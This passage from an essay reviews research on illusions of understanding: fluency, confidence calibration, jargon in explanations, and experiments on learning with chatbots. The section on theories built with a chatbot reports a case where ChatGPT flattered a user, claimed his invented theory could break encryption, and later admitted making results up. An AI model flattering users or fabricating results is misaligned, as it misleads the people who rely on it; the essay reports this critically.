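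The role of fluency is less certain than the difference in scores. Students who agreed that "the instructor was effective at teaching" felt they had learned more, and once the researchers controlled for this agreement, the type of class no longer predicted how much students felt they had learned. The researchers treated the statement as a measure of fluency because students in further interviews said they took it to mean clear, organised and smooth teaching. But a student who feels she learned a lot will probably call the teacher effective for that reason, so the correlation can't show which came first. The students also didn't predict their scores, so they may have been right that they learned a great deal in the lecture and wrong only about which class taught them more.

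Students elsewhere have not all reacted this way. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, a 2021 analysis of course surveys, agrees with the Harvard result: 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group work said they had learned a great deal, against 77% in classes with little. But in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised trial, medical students felt that they learned more in the active sessions, perhaps because they had years of practice at judging their own learning. In a 2022 trial, *Dependence of learning outcomes in flipped and lecture classrooms on review questions*, students who had lectures got the same exam scores as a "flipped" class but believed that theirs were lower, although they could look up the class's marks at any time. Polished teaching therefore doesn't always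 make students feel that they learned more, but in several of these studies, students' sense of how much they were learning didn't match their scores.

A mistaken feeling can also be corrected. Near the start of a later course, an instructor spent 20 minutes telling students about the Harvard result, and they were most interested in the idea that fluency can mislead. By the end of the semester, over 65% said their view of active learning had improved. Deslauriers and colleagues also advise giving an exam as early as possible, so that students can see how much they have learned.

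### Bias and relative accuracy

Researchers measure a learner's overconfidence separately from the ability to tell which subjects they understand. Suppose Peter asks a chatbot about four subjects, writes down the score he expects on each, and takes an unaided test:

| Subject | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigerators | 90 | 40 |
| Tides | 80 | 70 |
| Inflation | 60 | 50 |
| Vaccines | 50 | 30 |

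Bias is mean confidence minus mean score, so a positive number means overconfidence. Peter's confidence averages 70 and his scores average 47.5, so his bias is +22.5 points.

Relative accuracy is about whether he knows which subjects he understands better. The usual measure is gamma, which compares the subjects two at a time. Call a pair concordant if the subject with the higher confidence also has the higher score, and discordant if it has the lower one. If C is the number of concordant pairs and D the number of discordant pairs, then

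gamma = (C − D) / (C + D)

Four subjects make six pairs. Peter was surer of refrigerators than of tides or inflation but scored lower on them than on either, so those two pairs are discordant. The other four are concordant, and gamma is (4 − 2) / (4 + 2), or 0.33. A perfect ranking gives 1, a reversed ranking gives −1, and guessing averages 0. When there are no ties, the chance that the subject he feels surer of is the one he knows better is (1 + gamma) / 2, which for Peter is two in three.

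If Peter subtracted 22.5 points from every estimate, his bias would fall to zero but his gamma would not change. If he had time to reread two subjects, he would still pick vaccines and inflation and leave out refrigerators, his second-worst subject. Gamma matters more than bias for deciding what to study next, but less for deciding when to stop.

With only six pairs, changing one pair from discordant to concordant raises gamma by 0.33, so one person's gamma over a few subjects means little, and researchers average over many people. Gamma also ignores ties, so it is undefined for the man in the first section who expected 60 on every subject. In their sketching study, Wiley and colleagues had to drop 32 of 220 students who had given every text the same rating or had data missing. Published averages therefore tend to leave out the readers who could see no difference between subjects.

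### Which texts have I understood?

People are poor at this kind of ranking. *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval* (2026) reports average gammas of about 0.25 to 0.27 for people's judgments of how well they understood texts. At 0.27, the text a reader feels surer of is the better understood one about 64 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss. Studies of children have found gammas of zero or lower.

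The psychologist Keith Thiede and colleagues had people read several texts and then, before rating how well they understood each one, write down five keywords that captured its essence. Readers who wrote the keywords after a delay judged their understanding more accurately, with a gamma of about 0.70 against 0.27 without keywords, according to *Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension*. A gamma of 0.70 means that when they rated one text as better understood than another, they were right about 85 times in 100. They also made better choices about what to reread and ended up understanding more. Keywords written straight after reading did not give this advantage. Delayed summaries work in much the same way, and in a study of sixth-graders delayed keywords raised gamma to about 0.40.

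The delay probably works because, as Wolfe and Bowdle noted, the textbase fades faster than the situation model. After a while, readers have to draw their keywords from the situation model, which a test of understanding also draws on. Hughes and Thomas (2022), in *When Memory and Metamemory Align*, similarly explain that delayed judgments about word pairs are more accurate because people then rely on what they can retrieve from long-term memory. But waiting helps little if the answer is visible. Koriat and Bjork note that delayed judgments of word pairs improve when people see only the first word, but not when they see the whole pair again. Someone who returns to a chat the next day and scrolls up to the explanation is likewise seeing the answer again.

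Readers rarely test themselves unprompted. Ariel, Karpicke and colleagues (2021) found that asking people to judge their learning of a text mostly didn't improve their comprehension, partly because they didn't try to recall the text before judging. People who were told to recall it before judging learned much more. Koriat and Bjork, in *Illusions of competence during study can be remedied by manipulations*, found that people who had taken a test gave less inflated estimates of their learning when they studied again.

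Drawing can also help learners judge how well they understand a text, if the drawing shows how things cause one another. In an experiment that Wiley and colleagues describe, fifth-graders who drew the causal relations in a text judged their understanding more accurately, while those who drew only the objects it mentioned were no more accurate than children who drew nothing.

Wiley and colleagues gave students six extracts of about 950 words from a geoscience textbook. Some students got illustrations with all six, some with three, and some with none, and the researchers asked half of the students to sketch as they read. After each extract, students predicted how many of five questions requiring inference they would get right. One question asked in what weather anchovies, which like cold water, do best off Peru. The extract on El Niño never mentions anchovies, so students had to work out that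 more rain in the western Pacific goes with cold water rising in the east.

Students judged their own understanding especially inaccurately when only some extracts had illustrations. Some presumably felt surer of a subject because it had a picture, whether or not they had understood it. Sketching made their judgments more accurate and reduced the differences in accuracy between the three conditions.

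### When ease is a good sign

Still, fluency is often a good guide to learning. A reader who finds one chemistry chapter easy and another hard will usually do better on the easy one. In Koriat and Bjork's experiment, students expected to remember the strongly associated pairs best, and did. Two posts on Improve with Metacognition, titled *Does Processing Fluency Really Matter for Metacognition in Actual Learning Situations?*, make the same point. They also object that many laboratory studies vary how easily people can see or hear the material, which has little to do with how hard it is. The second post calls it unlikely that such contrived effects harm how students study in real life.

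Sometimes what makes a text feel easier also makes it easier to learn from. In a study that Wiley and colleagues cite, adding six relevant illustrations to a short text on lightning raised both readers' judgments of their understanding and their scores, so it did not make them more overconfident.

Ease of reading is a useful sign of understanding when it comes from what the reader already knows, but it is misleading when it comes from the presentation. Textbook prose keeps some of a subject's difficulty, so readers who slow down learn something about their own knowledge. An LLM will explain inflation and quantum tunnelling in equally smooth paragraphs, and will simplify either on request. If every subject reads easily, ease can't help readers judge which ones they understand better, though only studies of chatbot users can show how far this happens in practice.

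### Do the weakest learners judge worst?

Deslauriers and colleagues also suggested that beginners are worse judges of their learning than people who know more. The idea goes back to the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning, who in 1999 tested people on logic, grammar and humour. On average, those in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile but estimated that they were at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that this happens because people need the same knowledge to recognise a good answer as to produce one.

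Some of the pattern Kruger and Dunning found would appear even if low performers were no worse than anyone else at judging their own ability. If a hundred people had no idea how they did and all put themselves at the 60th percentile, the bottom quarter, whose true average is about the 12th, would overestimate themselves by nearly 50 points, and the top quarter would underestimate themselves by nearly 30. Regression to the mean adds to the pattern, since some people score in the bottom quarter because of bad luck that day.

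In 2020, Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski tested the idea in a way that avoids these problems. They had 929 people estimate their own intelligence and take a reasoning test. If low ability made people worse judges of themselves, the estimates of low scorers should have been more scattered, and the line relating estimates to scores should have bent. They found no significant difference in scatter, and the line was almost perfectly straight. They concluded that the effect may exist for some skills but is probably much smaller than people had thought.

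This result does not settle the question for learning from explanations, because it concerns intelligence rather than a subject someone has just read about. In the Harvard study, feelings of learning followed scores more closely among students who began with more knowledge of physics, though the evidence was only moderately strong. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* treats the size of the artefact as an open question. The dispute is about whether weak learners judge themselves less accurately than strong ones do, but someone at the 12th percentile who expects to be at the 62nd will stop studying too early either way.

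## What technical terms do to the sense of understanding

Technical terms slow most readers down and usually make a text harder to follow. Yet psychologists have found that people can be more satisfied with an explanation that contains terms they don't know than with the same explanation in plain words. If people judged a text only by how easily it read, they would feel less sure of the version with the technical terms.

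In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) report nine online experiments with 6,698 people. They wrote short explanations of things that few people have studied, such as why some hard candy gives off a flash of light when crushed, and varied how much jargon (specialist vocabulary) each contained.

### Crushed candy

One explanation of why crushed candy flashes read, "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light." This is circular because it only restates what the reader wanted explained. Another version replaced the plain words with jargon: "Because charged leptons collide, visible electromagnetic waves can be released." A longer version added the leptons and electromagnetic waves to the plain sentence.

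Charged leptons are the family of particles that includes electrons, and visible light is an electromagnetic wave. A physicist might guess from the jargon that electricity is involved, but the jargon doesn't explain what crushing has to do with it. Cruz and Lombrozo also wrote a complete explanation, in which crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, the static discharges, and something absorbs the energy and re-emits it as visible light. A "partial" explanation gave some of the mechanism.

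People rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how satisfying and how comprehensible it was. The table shows how much jargon changed the average ratings compared with the plain version.

| Explanation | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon replacing plain words | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon replacing plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10 | −0.48 |
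| Partial | −0.02 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | −0.08 | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

Changes of 0.10 or less are too small to tell apart from zero. Jargon therefore raised satisfaction only with circular explanations, and it made every kind harder to follow except circular explanations that kept their plain words.

In a later experiment, people rated their satisfaction with circular and complete explanations. The coefficients imply averages of about 2.9 for plain circular explanations, 3.8 for circular ones with jargon, and 4.3 for plain complete ones. Adding a few unexplained terms to a circular explanation therefore closed roughly two thirds of the gap between it and a complete one. Still, 3.8 is just below the middle of the scale, so most readers probably weren't very impressed.

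### Terms that seem to fill a gap

Cruz and Lombrozo think people notice the gap in a circular explanation when the wording is plain, but assume that a technical term fills it. To test this, they asked people to what extent each explanation had gaps. Adding jargon made circular explanations seem less incomplete, and had a weaker effect on complete ones. Jargon also made readers think the writer was more of an expert. But respect for the writer can't explain the result, because jargon had the same effect on perceived expertise in complete explanations without making them more satisfying.

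Cruz and Lombrozo used invented words to rule out the possibility that readers had learned something from the real terms. In an explanation of why food waste produces greenhouse gases, they rearranged the letters of "hydrolysis and acidogenesis" to make "dryholysis and egenacidosis". People still found circular explanations more satisfying when they contained such words. The same thing happened when the explanations looked like social media posts. *Specialist jargon hides trivialities*, an article in the Swiss research magazine Horizons, quotes one of these posts, which used the invented word "plotens" in the claim that "when candy plotens are crushed, this can result in visible light".

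In the experiments with invented words, the drop in perceived gaps statistically accounted for the whole rise in satisfaction. This is only suggestive, because people gave both ratings within a minute or so of each other and may have been expressing one opinion twice. Two experiments that made people encounter the gap provide better evidence.

In one study, 1,026 people rated an explanation, spent at least 30 seconds on a question that only the complete version answered, and then rated the original explanation again. Jargon raised the ratings of circular explanations by about 0.95 points the first time and 0.55 the second.

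In the other, 512 people read four circular explanations and then wrote their own, the same exercise that exposes the illusion of explanatory depth. Their satisfaction fell by 0.42 points for the jargon versions and rose by 0.13 for the plain ones, perhaps because a plain restatement is easy to reproduce. Neither exercise removed the preference for jargon. People who had just tried to explain the flash themselves still preferred the version with the term by about half a point.

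### Readers who expect to explain well

Cruz and Lombrozo also asked people to predict how good others would find an explanation they wrote. After reading jargon, people expected to do better. The researchers then had 421 strangers rate the explanations people actually wrote.

Cruz and Lombrozo had predicted that reading jargon would make people overestimate their own explanations, but writers underestimated themselves whether or not they had read it. So the researchers ran an unplanned analysis of whether the writers' estimates rose and fell with the strangers' ratings. This is close to the relative accuracy that gamma measures, as opposed to bias.

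Only 22.3% of the explanations people wrote after reading jargon contained any jargon. When writers left the jargon out, their estimates before writing were almost unrelated to the ratings, with a correlation of 0.06, which rose to 0.16 for their estimates after writing. For people who had read plain explanations, the correlation was 0.15 before writing and 0.30 after.

Before writing, the same people who left out the jargon had expected to do 0.79 points better than people who read plain explanations expected to do. The strangers rated them only 0.14 points better, a difference that could be chance. Reading the term had made the writers more confident in explanations that they then wrote without it.

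These results are weaker than the others. Even the 0.30 correlation is low, and Cruz and Lombrozo had excluded people who refused to answer or said they didn't know, who may have learned the most from trying. The strangers who rated the explanations were also laypeople, and they rated explanations that kept the jargon 0.92 points higher than the plain ones. Writers counted as well calibrated if they predicted the ratings of readers who could make the same mistake, and nobody checked which explanations were correct.

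### Brain scans in psychology

The best-known earlier work on this is *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), by Deena Weisberg and colleagues. They gave people psychological findings with good or bad explanations. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one, that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, only restated the finding. Some versions also mentioned brain scans and circuits in the frontal lobe, which added nothing to the explanation.

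Among 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students, the brain scans raised ratings of the bad explanations. The scans didn't raise those ratings among 48 experts, who rated the good explanations lower with the scans than without them.

Later studies have given mixed results. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg and two colleagues, 2015) describes three studies by other researchers that found the effect again. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 60 experiments that found a mild effect among laypeople. The researchers also tested for the effect in 887 biology and biochemistry students in Göttingen between 2008 and 2022, using only the example about knowing a fact. On a scale from −2 to 2, adding neuroscience lowered the rating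 of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and hardly changed the rating of the bad one.

Väth and colleagues then ran an online study of 430 people using all 18 of Weisberg's findings. Adding neuroscience to an explanation raised the ratings it got from people with little expertise. This effect shrank as expertise grew, but it was about the same for good and bad explanations. People rated good explanations only slightly higher than bad ones, with averages of 0.89 and 0.20 on a scale from −3 to 3. Some experts with years in academia gave top marks to sentences that only restated the result.

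A broader version of the claim has replicated less well. In 2016, researchers reported that people prefer explanations containing irrelevant information from a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of something biological. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, could not reproduce this in three preregistered experiments, and they suggest that the effect may be changing over time. FORRT's replication database lists another failed replication, from 2023, in its entry *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, but that result is harder to interpret because participants did not clearly prefer good explanations to bad ones either.

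Cruz and Lombrozo collected their data between December 2023 and November 2024, so their effect has not faded with time, though all the evidence comes from one team. It may differ from the effects of brain scans and irrelevant chemistry because those are added to an explanation, whereas "charged leptons collide" takes the place of the cause.

### Correct terms on demand

An LLM can put a correct technical term into any explanation, and a reader who doesn't know the term can't tell whether it helps explain anything. Cruz and Lombrozo suggest that this makes illusions of understanding more likely. If training rewards a model for explanations that people like, and people like jargon in thin explanations, the model may learn to add jargon, and a satisfied reader stops asking questions. This is an inference, since Cruz and Lombrozo wrote the explanations in their experiments themselves.

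*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) showed people pictures meant to reveal how an AI system had reached a decision. People thought they understood the system better, and trusted it more, when the picture came with an explanation written by an LLM. They rated their own understanding, so it is unclear whether they understood more, and the study did not test the effect of jargon separately.

How hard LLM-generated text is to read seems to depend on the task. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) found the LLM's articles harder to read than people's. But in *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers in technical fields compared scientific summaries with an LLM's simplified versions and preferred the simplified versions for understanding in 73 of 92 judgments.

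Telling an AI that you haven't understood doesn't reliably get you a simpler explanation. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025) measured the complexity of an LLM's explanations before and after people signalled that they hadn't understood. Afterwards the text was about 15% less complex on sleep and 14% less on black holes, but 38% more complex on the board game Quarto. Only 14 dialogues included these signals, and models have improved since.

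None of these studies varied the jargon in AI-generated answers and then tested what readers could do with the answers. Cruz and Lombrozo found that jargon did not make complete explanations more satisfying. This counts against the worry about jargon in chatbot answers, because chatbots usually go through the steps when asked how something works.

The risk is probably greatest with short answers. Suppose Peter had asked for one sentence and received "a refrigerator cools using a vapour-compression cycle". That is correct, but it does little more than name what he asked about. Anyone who searched for "plotens" would soon become suspicious, but a search for "vapour-compression cycle" would bring up thousands of pages confirming that refrigerators use one.

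### Theories built with a chatbot

Some people have gone further and built theories out of a chatbot's vocabulary. The best-documented case is Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario, whom Milton (2026) profiled in "Man vs. Machine" in *Toronto Life*. In May 2025, Brooks asked ChatGPT about pi and began to speculate that numbers might change over time. ChatGPT named the idea "chronoarithmics", gave him code to test it, and claimed the theory could break modern encryption. Brooks had no training in computer science and didn't know what the code was doing. On ChatGPT's advice, he wrote to security agencies. A cryptography expert sent him puzzles to crack with the theory, then stopped replying.

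Brooks repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether the theory was real, and it kept reassuring him. After nearly three weeks, he described the theory to Gemini as a neutral hypothetical and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance of such a discovery close to zero, and ChatGPT then admitted that it had made the results up. By then his conversation with ChatGPT had taken about 300 hours and filled 3,000 pages, according to Futurism, which cites *The New York Times*. He is now suing OpenAI.

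Vocabulary was only part of this. ChatGPT also praised him in nearly every reply, and we can't tell from one man's story how much each contributed. But he had a name, code and a draft patent application for a theory he couldn't use to work out anything himself.

In the LessWrong post *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, eggsyntax argues that far more people have wrongly believed they made a discovery with an LLM than have made one. The post's advice includes asking what a theory predicts that other theories don't. In the comments, eggsyntax describes submissions that add quantities in different units, and parodies them by adding the seconds since the Big Bang to a level of "meaningness". One reader recognised his own project in the description and felt "crushed and humiliated", but half persuaded himself that the post didn't apply to him and carried on.

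Other commenters thought the demand for predictions was too strict, since scientists also do useful work by explaining what is already known, as Darwin did. Eggsyntax largely agreed, but feared that people who had been fooled would all claim to be the exception. Darwin did, however, write that his theory would be disproved if any part of a species were shown to have formed solely for the good of another.

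### What a term holds for someone who knows it

Technical terms are still useful. For someone who already has the mental model, a term is a short way of calling it up. Latent heat, for example, is the heat a substance absorbs as it boils, without getting any hotter. Boiling away a gram of water takes as much heat as warming more than 500 grams by one degree. Someone who has this model can work out why sweating cools the skin, why steam burns worse than boiling water, and why engineers have the coolant boil inside a refrigerator's pipes, where it takes up heat from the food. A reader who has only the phrase can't work these things out, but still needs it to read the next chapter or question an engineer.

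*A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus* points out that replacing terms such as "NP-hard" with everyday paraphrases can make a summary less precise. "NP-hard" describes problems at least as hard as every problem in a certain large class, and "very difficult" leaves out that comparison. Rogers and Shulman (2025), in *Scientific jargon can be ‘satisfying’ — but misleading*, describe this choice between precision and clarity as a familiar dilemma for scientists who write for the public.

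Lombrozo told Horizons that jargon is often a good cue to expertise. In several of the nine experiments, it also made people more inclined to consult an expert before believing the explanation, which is a sensible reaction to an unfamiliar word. A term like "vapour-compression cycle" can usefully remind readers to look something up, as long as they don't assume they already understand how refrigerators work.

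### Two checks for any term

A reader can check what a term adds to an explanation by replacing it with its definition, as Yudkowsky recommends in his essay *Taboo Your Words*. For example, two people who disagree about whether a tree that falls unheard makes a sound can both stop using the word "sound". One then talks about vibrations in the air and the other about someone's experience of hearing, and they find that they no longer disagree.

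In the candy example, the check turns "Because charged leptons collide, visible electromagnetic waves can be released" into "Because particles such as electrons collide, light can be released". The new sentence doesn't mention candy or crushing, so it can't explain why crushing candy makes light. "Plotens" fails the check because it has no definition. In the complete explanation, "static electricity" becomes a build-up of electric charge that can jump across a gap, and the reader can still follow the steps from the crushing to the light.

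Readers should replace each technical term with its definition from memory, because a chatbot will supply a definition as smoothly as it supplied the term. Definitions often contain other technical terms, which readers should replace in the same way until they reach things they could recognise or measure.

Learners can also ask what would be different if the term did not apply. Chemists call the light from crushed candy triboluminescence, which means light from rubbing or crushing. If candy were not triboluminescent, it would not flash when someone crushed it. This only restates the observation, so the word names the flash without explaining what causes it.

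The complete explanation is better because it leads to a prediction. A substance in the candy has to absorb the energy of the discharge and give it out again as visible light, so candy without a suitable substance should flash much more faintly. Plain sugar does, because most of the light from its discharge is ultraviolet, which people can't see. Wintergreen candy is far brighter because its flavouring absorbs the ultraviolet and glows blue.

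## What people learn from reading generated explanations

Researchers have given the same unaided tests to people who studied with an AI and people who studied without one. The results vary with what people ask the AI to do and with how the group without AI spends its time.

### Thirty-five minutes with ChatGPT

Most people who learn from a chatbot get no instructions on how to use it. Contractor and Reyes tested similar conditions in an experiment at Middlebury College in Vermont. Each of the 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. Everyone got an introductory text of about 1,300 words. One group also got a logged-in ChatGPT account, and about 70% of that group used it. The other group could use Google, Wikipedia and the college library, but no AI.

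All the students then answered five multiple-choice questions without help. The group without AI got 56.3% right, and the group with AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher. A week later the students came back, not knowing there would be another test, and answered ten questions. The group without AI got 50.0% right, and the group with AI scored 3.9 points higher. On each test, the AI group's average advantage was less than half a question.

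The gains were 0.28 standard deviations on the day and 0.21 a week later. Contractor and Reyes point out that the first figure is close to the 0.29 found for human tutoring programmes. That comparison favours ChatGPT, because it is much easier to raise scores on a topic students read about minutes earlier. A fairer comparison is with 14 other experiments in which people learned with an AI and took a test without it. Their average gain was 0.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29.

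Some of the gain on the first test may come from rule-breaking, which was more common during that test among students who had used AI while studying. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this accounts for about a fifth of the gain. When they left out everyone who admitted to breaking the rules, the effect fell from 0.28 to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later, so the second gain avoids this problem, but it is less certain. If AI had no effect, a difference that large would still turn up about 7% of the time. The estimate of the second gain also fell between drafts of the paper, from 5.1 points in July 2026 to 3.9 in October.

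The multiple-choice questions asked students to recall key information and identify core mechanisms, so a reader who remembered what the text said, and little more, could have done well on many of them. The essays are a better sign of understanding. A week after studying, students wrote a second essay answering a different question on the same topic, without AI or notes. Graders who didn't know which group a student was in rated the AI group's essays 0.24 standard deviations higher, though this result is also borderline. The largest difference was in the use of evidence and examples.

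Both groups studied for about 33 minutes on average, so extra time doesn't explain why the students with AI learned more. They spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching for information. They also enjoyed the task a little more.

### What the students believed

After the second test, Contractor and Reyes asked students how many questions they had got right, and how many they would have got right in the other group. Students who had been allowed to use AI thought it had raised their scores by 3.0 points, close to the measured gain of 3.9. Students without AI thought it would have raised theirs by 25.5 points.

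Both groups guessed that they had got 37% to 38% of the questions right, when the true average was about 51%. Right after studying, their average rating of their own knowledge, on a scale from 0 to 10, had risen from about 1.5 to 4.8 in the group without AI and by about the same amount in the group with it. The students with AI had therefore learned slightly more without feeling that they had, whereas the usual complaint is that chatbots make people feel they have learned more than they have.

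These averages can't show whether individual students knew how much AI had helped them. But on average, students who hadn't used AI for this task expected far too much of it, even though most students at the college already used AI. Using it for the task seems to have corrected those expectations.

### Asking for explanations or for answers

Contractor and Reyes also read the students' conversations with ChatGPT. They classed 61% of the users as working with it, mostly by asking it to explain concepts. They found that 9% had it do the work, mostly drafting the essay, and 27% did both. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each group's scores differed from those of students without AI.

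| How students used ChatGPT | Test, same day | Test, a week later | Essay, same day | Essay, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.09 | +0.23 |
| Both | +0.58 | +0.28 | +0.89 | +0.25 |
| Having the work done | +0.29 | −0.24 | +1.50 | −0.14 |

The students who had ChatGPT do the work handed in by far the best essays, and a week later they had no advantage. But they made up only 9% of users, about six people, so chance could easily explain their lower score on the second test. Students also chose how to use ChatGPT, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. Those who both asked for explanations and had ChatGPT write some of the text had the largest gain on the first test, so having it write some of the text didn't obviously prevent learning. The groupings also depend on how the students' use was coded. In the July draft, Contractor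 and Reyes classed 32% of users as having the work done.

Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024), in *AI Meets the Classroom*, found a similar contrast among students at a German university who were learning the programming language Python, nearly all of them beginners. The students had 45 minutes to complete as many as they could of 24 short lessons, each with an explanation, an example and an exercise. They took a 20-question test before the lessons and another after. Some could consult GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, during the lessons.

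In Lehmann and colleagues' first experiment, with 107 students, those with AI improved by 5.4 questions and those without it by 4.8. In the second, with 69 students, the gains were 5.0 and 4.2. The researchers report no effect, because chance could explain both differences. But the differences are about a fifth of the standard deviation of students' gains, close to the average Contractor and Reyes calculated over 14 experiments. Experiments this small would usually miss an effect of that size.

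In the first of the two experiments, the laboratory's software blocked copying and pasting, which the researchers had not intended. When they repeated the experiment with copying and pasting enabled, students with AI sent it an average of 7.7 messages, up from 4.5. Nearly all the extra messages asked for solutions to the exercises, and students sent 42% of such requests before trying the exercise.

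Students who could copy and paste completed 1.7 more exercises but did no better on the final test. Among students who had completed the same number of exercises, those who could paste answered 1.4 fewer questions correctly. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that these students covered more topics but understood each one less. With the number of completed exercises again held equal, each request for a solution was associated with about 0.3 fewer correct answers on the final test, and each request for an explanation with about 0.25 more. However, students who asked for more explanations did not score higher overall, perhaps because asking left less time for the next lesson.

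Part of this result comes from how the researchers counted exercises. They counted an exercise as completed even if GPT-3.5 solved it, so they are comparing a student who had GPT-3.5 solve five exercises with one who worked through five more. It would be surprising if the first student scored as well. The comparison still describes a real risk, because learners may count their own finished exercises the same way.

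The students may well have overestimated how much they learned. At the end, those with AI rated their own learning about a third of a point higher on a five-point scale than students without it who had improved by the same amount. The Middlebury students showed no such gap. In Lehmann's experiments, the program marked correct exercises as correct even when GPT-3.5 had solved them, which may have made the lesson seem to be going better than it was.

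Students in both experiments chose what to ask, so only a trial that changes how people use an AI can show whether asking for explanations makes the difference. Contractor and Reyes found six trials that steered learners towards such use, and four of them raised later test scores. In one, schoolchildren who had to take notes while an LLM helped them with a text scored about 0.13 standard deviations higher. In Chile, according to J-PAL's *Guiding College Students' AI use Improves Learning*, encouraging econometrics students to use an AI course assistant increased use but didn't improve their performance, while guidance on how to use it improved learning.

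Students who learn to ask an AI better questions do not always get better exam scores. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging GenAI policy and practice*, taught 431 programming students to ask an AI for help with learning instead of for solutions. Their four methods ranged from a two-sentence reminder to a task with several steps. Six weeks later, students were still writing better prompts, and those who had done more in the training had improved more, but the four groups got the same results in the final exam. Every group had some instruction, so we can't tell from the exam how students would have done without it.

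### Study time and other ways of studying

Contractor and Reyes caution that their result holds study time fixed, and that wide use of AI may not raise learning overall. Outside a laboratory, students who finish early can stop. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 Chinese pupils and found that adopting AI cut homework time by 30% and lowered monthly exam scores by 20%. According to Contractor and Reyes, the loss fell mainly on the pupils who finished fastest. Pupils who used AI but spent as long on their homework as those without it scored the same.

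Studies of university students have found losses too. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues gave some of 2,379 undergraduates an AI tutor for their course. The students with the tutor had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than students in other sections of the course, and they participated much less in its online activities. *AI Didn't Break Learning; It Removed the Need to Try* (2026) describes a smaller trial in which Barcaui had 120 undergraduates in Brazil study with or without ChatGPT. On a surprise test 45 days later, those who had used ChatGPT scored about 11 points lower.

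Neither university trial isolated the effect of reading explanations. Students with an AI tutor may learn less because its explanations are poor, because they skip the reading, or because they have it do their assignments. The lower grades at least show that good explanations from a chatbot don't make up for the rest of a course.

The benefit of an explanation also depends on what the reader would otherwise have read. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun (2025) compared LLMs with ordinary web search in seven experiments with 10,462 people. Participants learned about a subject, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, and then wrote advice for a friend. People who used an LLM wrote shorter and less original advice, and readers who didn't know where it came from were less inclined to follow it. This happened even when both groups saw the same facts. Melumad and Yun think people learn more deeply when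 they have to find sources, interpret them and fit them together.

In Melumad and Yun's experiments, people who had used an LLM also said they had learned less, so they did not have the illusion of understanding that critics of chatbots expect. But the experiments didn't fully test understanding, because participants wrote advice rather than solving new cases. Someone who has read a short summary may write short advice and still be able to explain why seedlings die if they aren't hardened off.

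Students at Middlebury learned slightly more with ChatGPT, which seems to contradict this. But they used it alongside an introductory text and had to write an essay, and the AI users spent more of their time reading and searching than other students did. A person who asks one question and stops after reading the answer doesn't do this additional work.

### Trying the problem first

In *Math Education with Large Language Models*, Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) isolated the effect of explanations by having GPT-4 write them in advance, so they knew exactly what each person read. About 1,200 adults practised mathematics problems online and then answered new ones. Some saw only the correct answer to each practice problem, while others also saw GPT-4's explanation. Some had to try each problem before seeing this material, while others saw it first.

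A survey of research on LLMs, *LLMs4All* (2025), gives approximate scores on the final test:

| What people saw | Saw it before trying | Tried the problem first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 50–52% | 52–55% |
| Answer and a standard explanation | 50–55% | 65–70% |
| Answer and a customised explanation | 55–60% | 65–70% |

An explanation added about 14 points for people who had tried the problem first and about 2 to 7 points for those who hadn't. Trying first made little difference for people who saw only the answer, so neither the attempt nor the explanation helped much by itself.

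Practice scores were misleading. People who saw the answer before trying got 85% to 90% of the practice problems right, compared with 30% to 40% for those who tried first, even though seeing the answer first was the worse method.

Someone who has tried a problem and got stuck probably reads the explanation to find the missing step. If the friend had asked Peter about the open refrigerator before Peter opened the chatbot, he might have read its reply with his own prediction in mind and asked where the warm place was.

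Before LLMs existed, researchers had noticed that students benefit from attempting a problem early. Tanmay Sinha and Manu Kapur (2021) combined 53 studies comparing students who worked on a problem before being taught how to solve it with students who had the lesson first. Those who began with the problem scored about 0.36 standard deviations higher on questions about concepts and on transfer, but young children did better with the lesson first.

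The timing of AI use may also matter. In a June 2026 study at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, 88 students used GPT-4o either while reading about new concepts, while solving problems, or while checking their answers. According to Asia Research News' *Uncovering Multidimensional Effects of Generative AI on Learning*, those who used it for the problems scored higher on a later test than those who used it for the concepts. The problem-solving group may have benefited from reading about the concepts unaided or from getting hints while they practised, and the study can't separate the two effects. In that group, the students who relied on AI most had the lowest scores.

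In a newsletter, *You Did Not Learn That With AI*, Illingworth (2026) mentions a trial with 1,176 students at four universities. He writes that a small change in the order of a task protected students' performance after they lost access to the AI. A newsletter's summary is weak evidence on its own, but it fits with Kumar's result that the order matters.

### What the reader already knows

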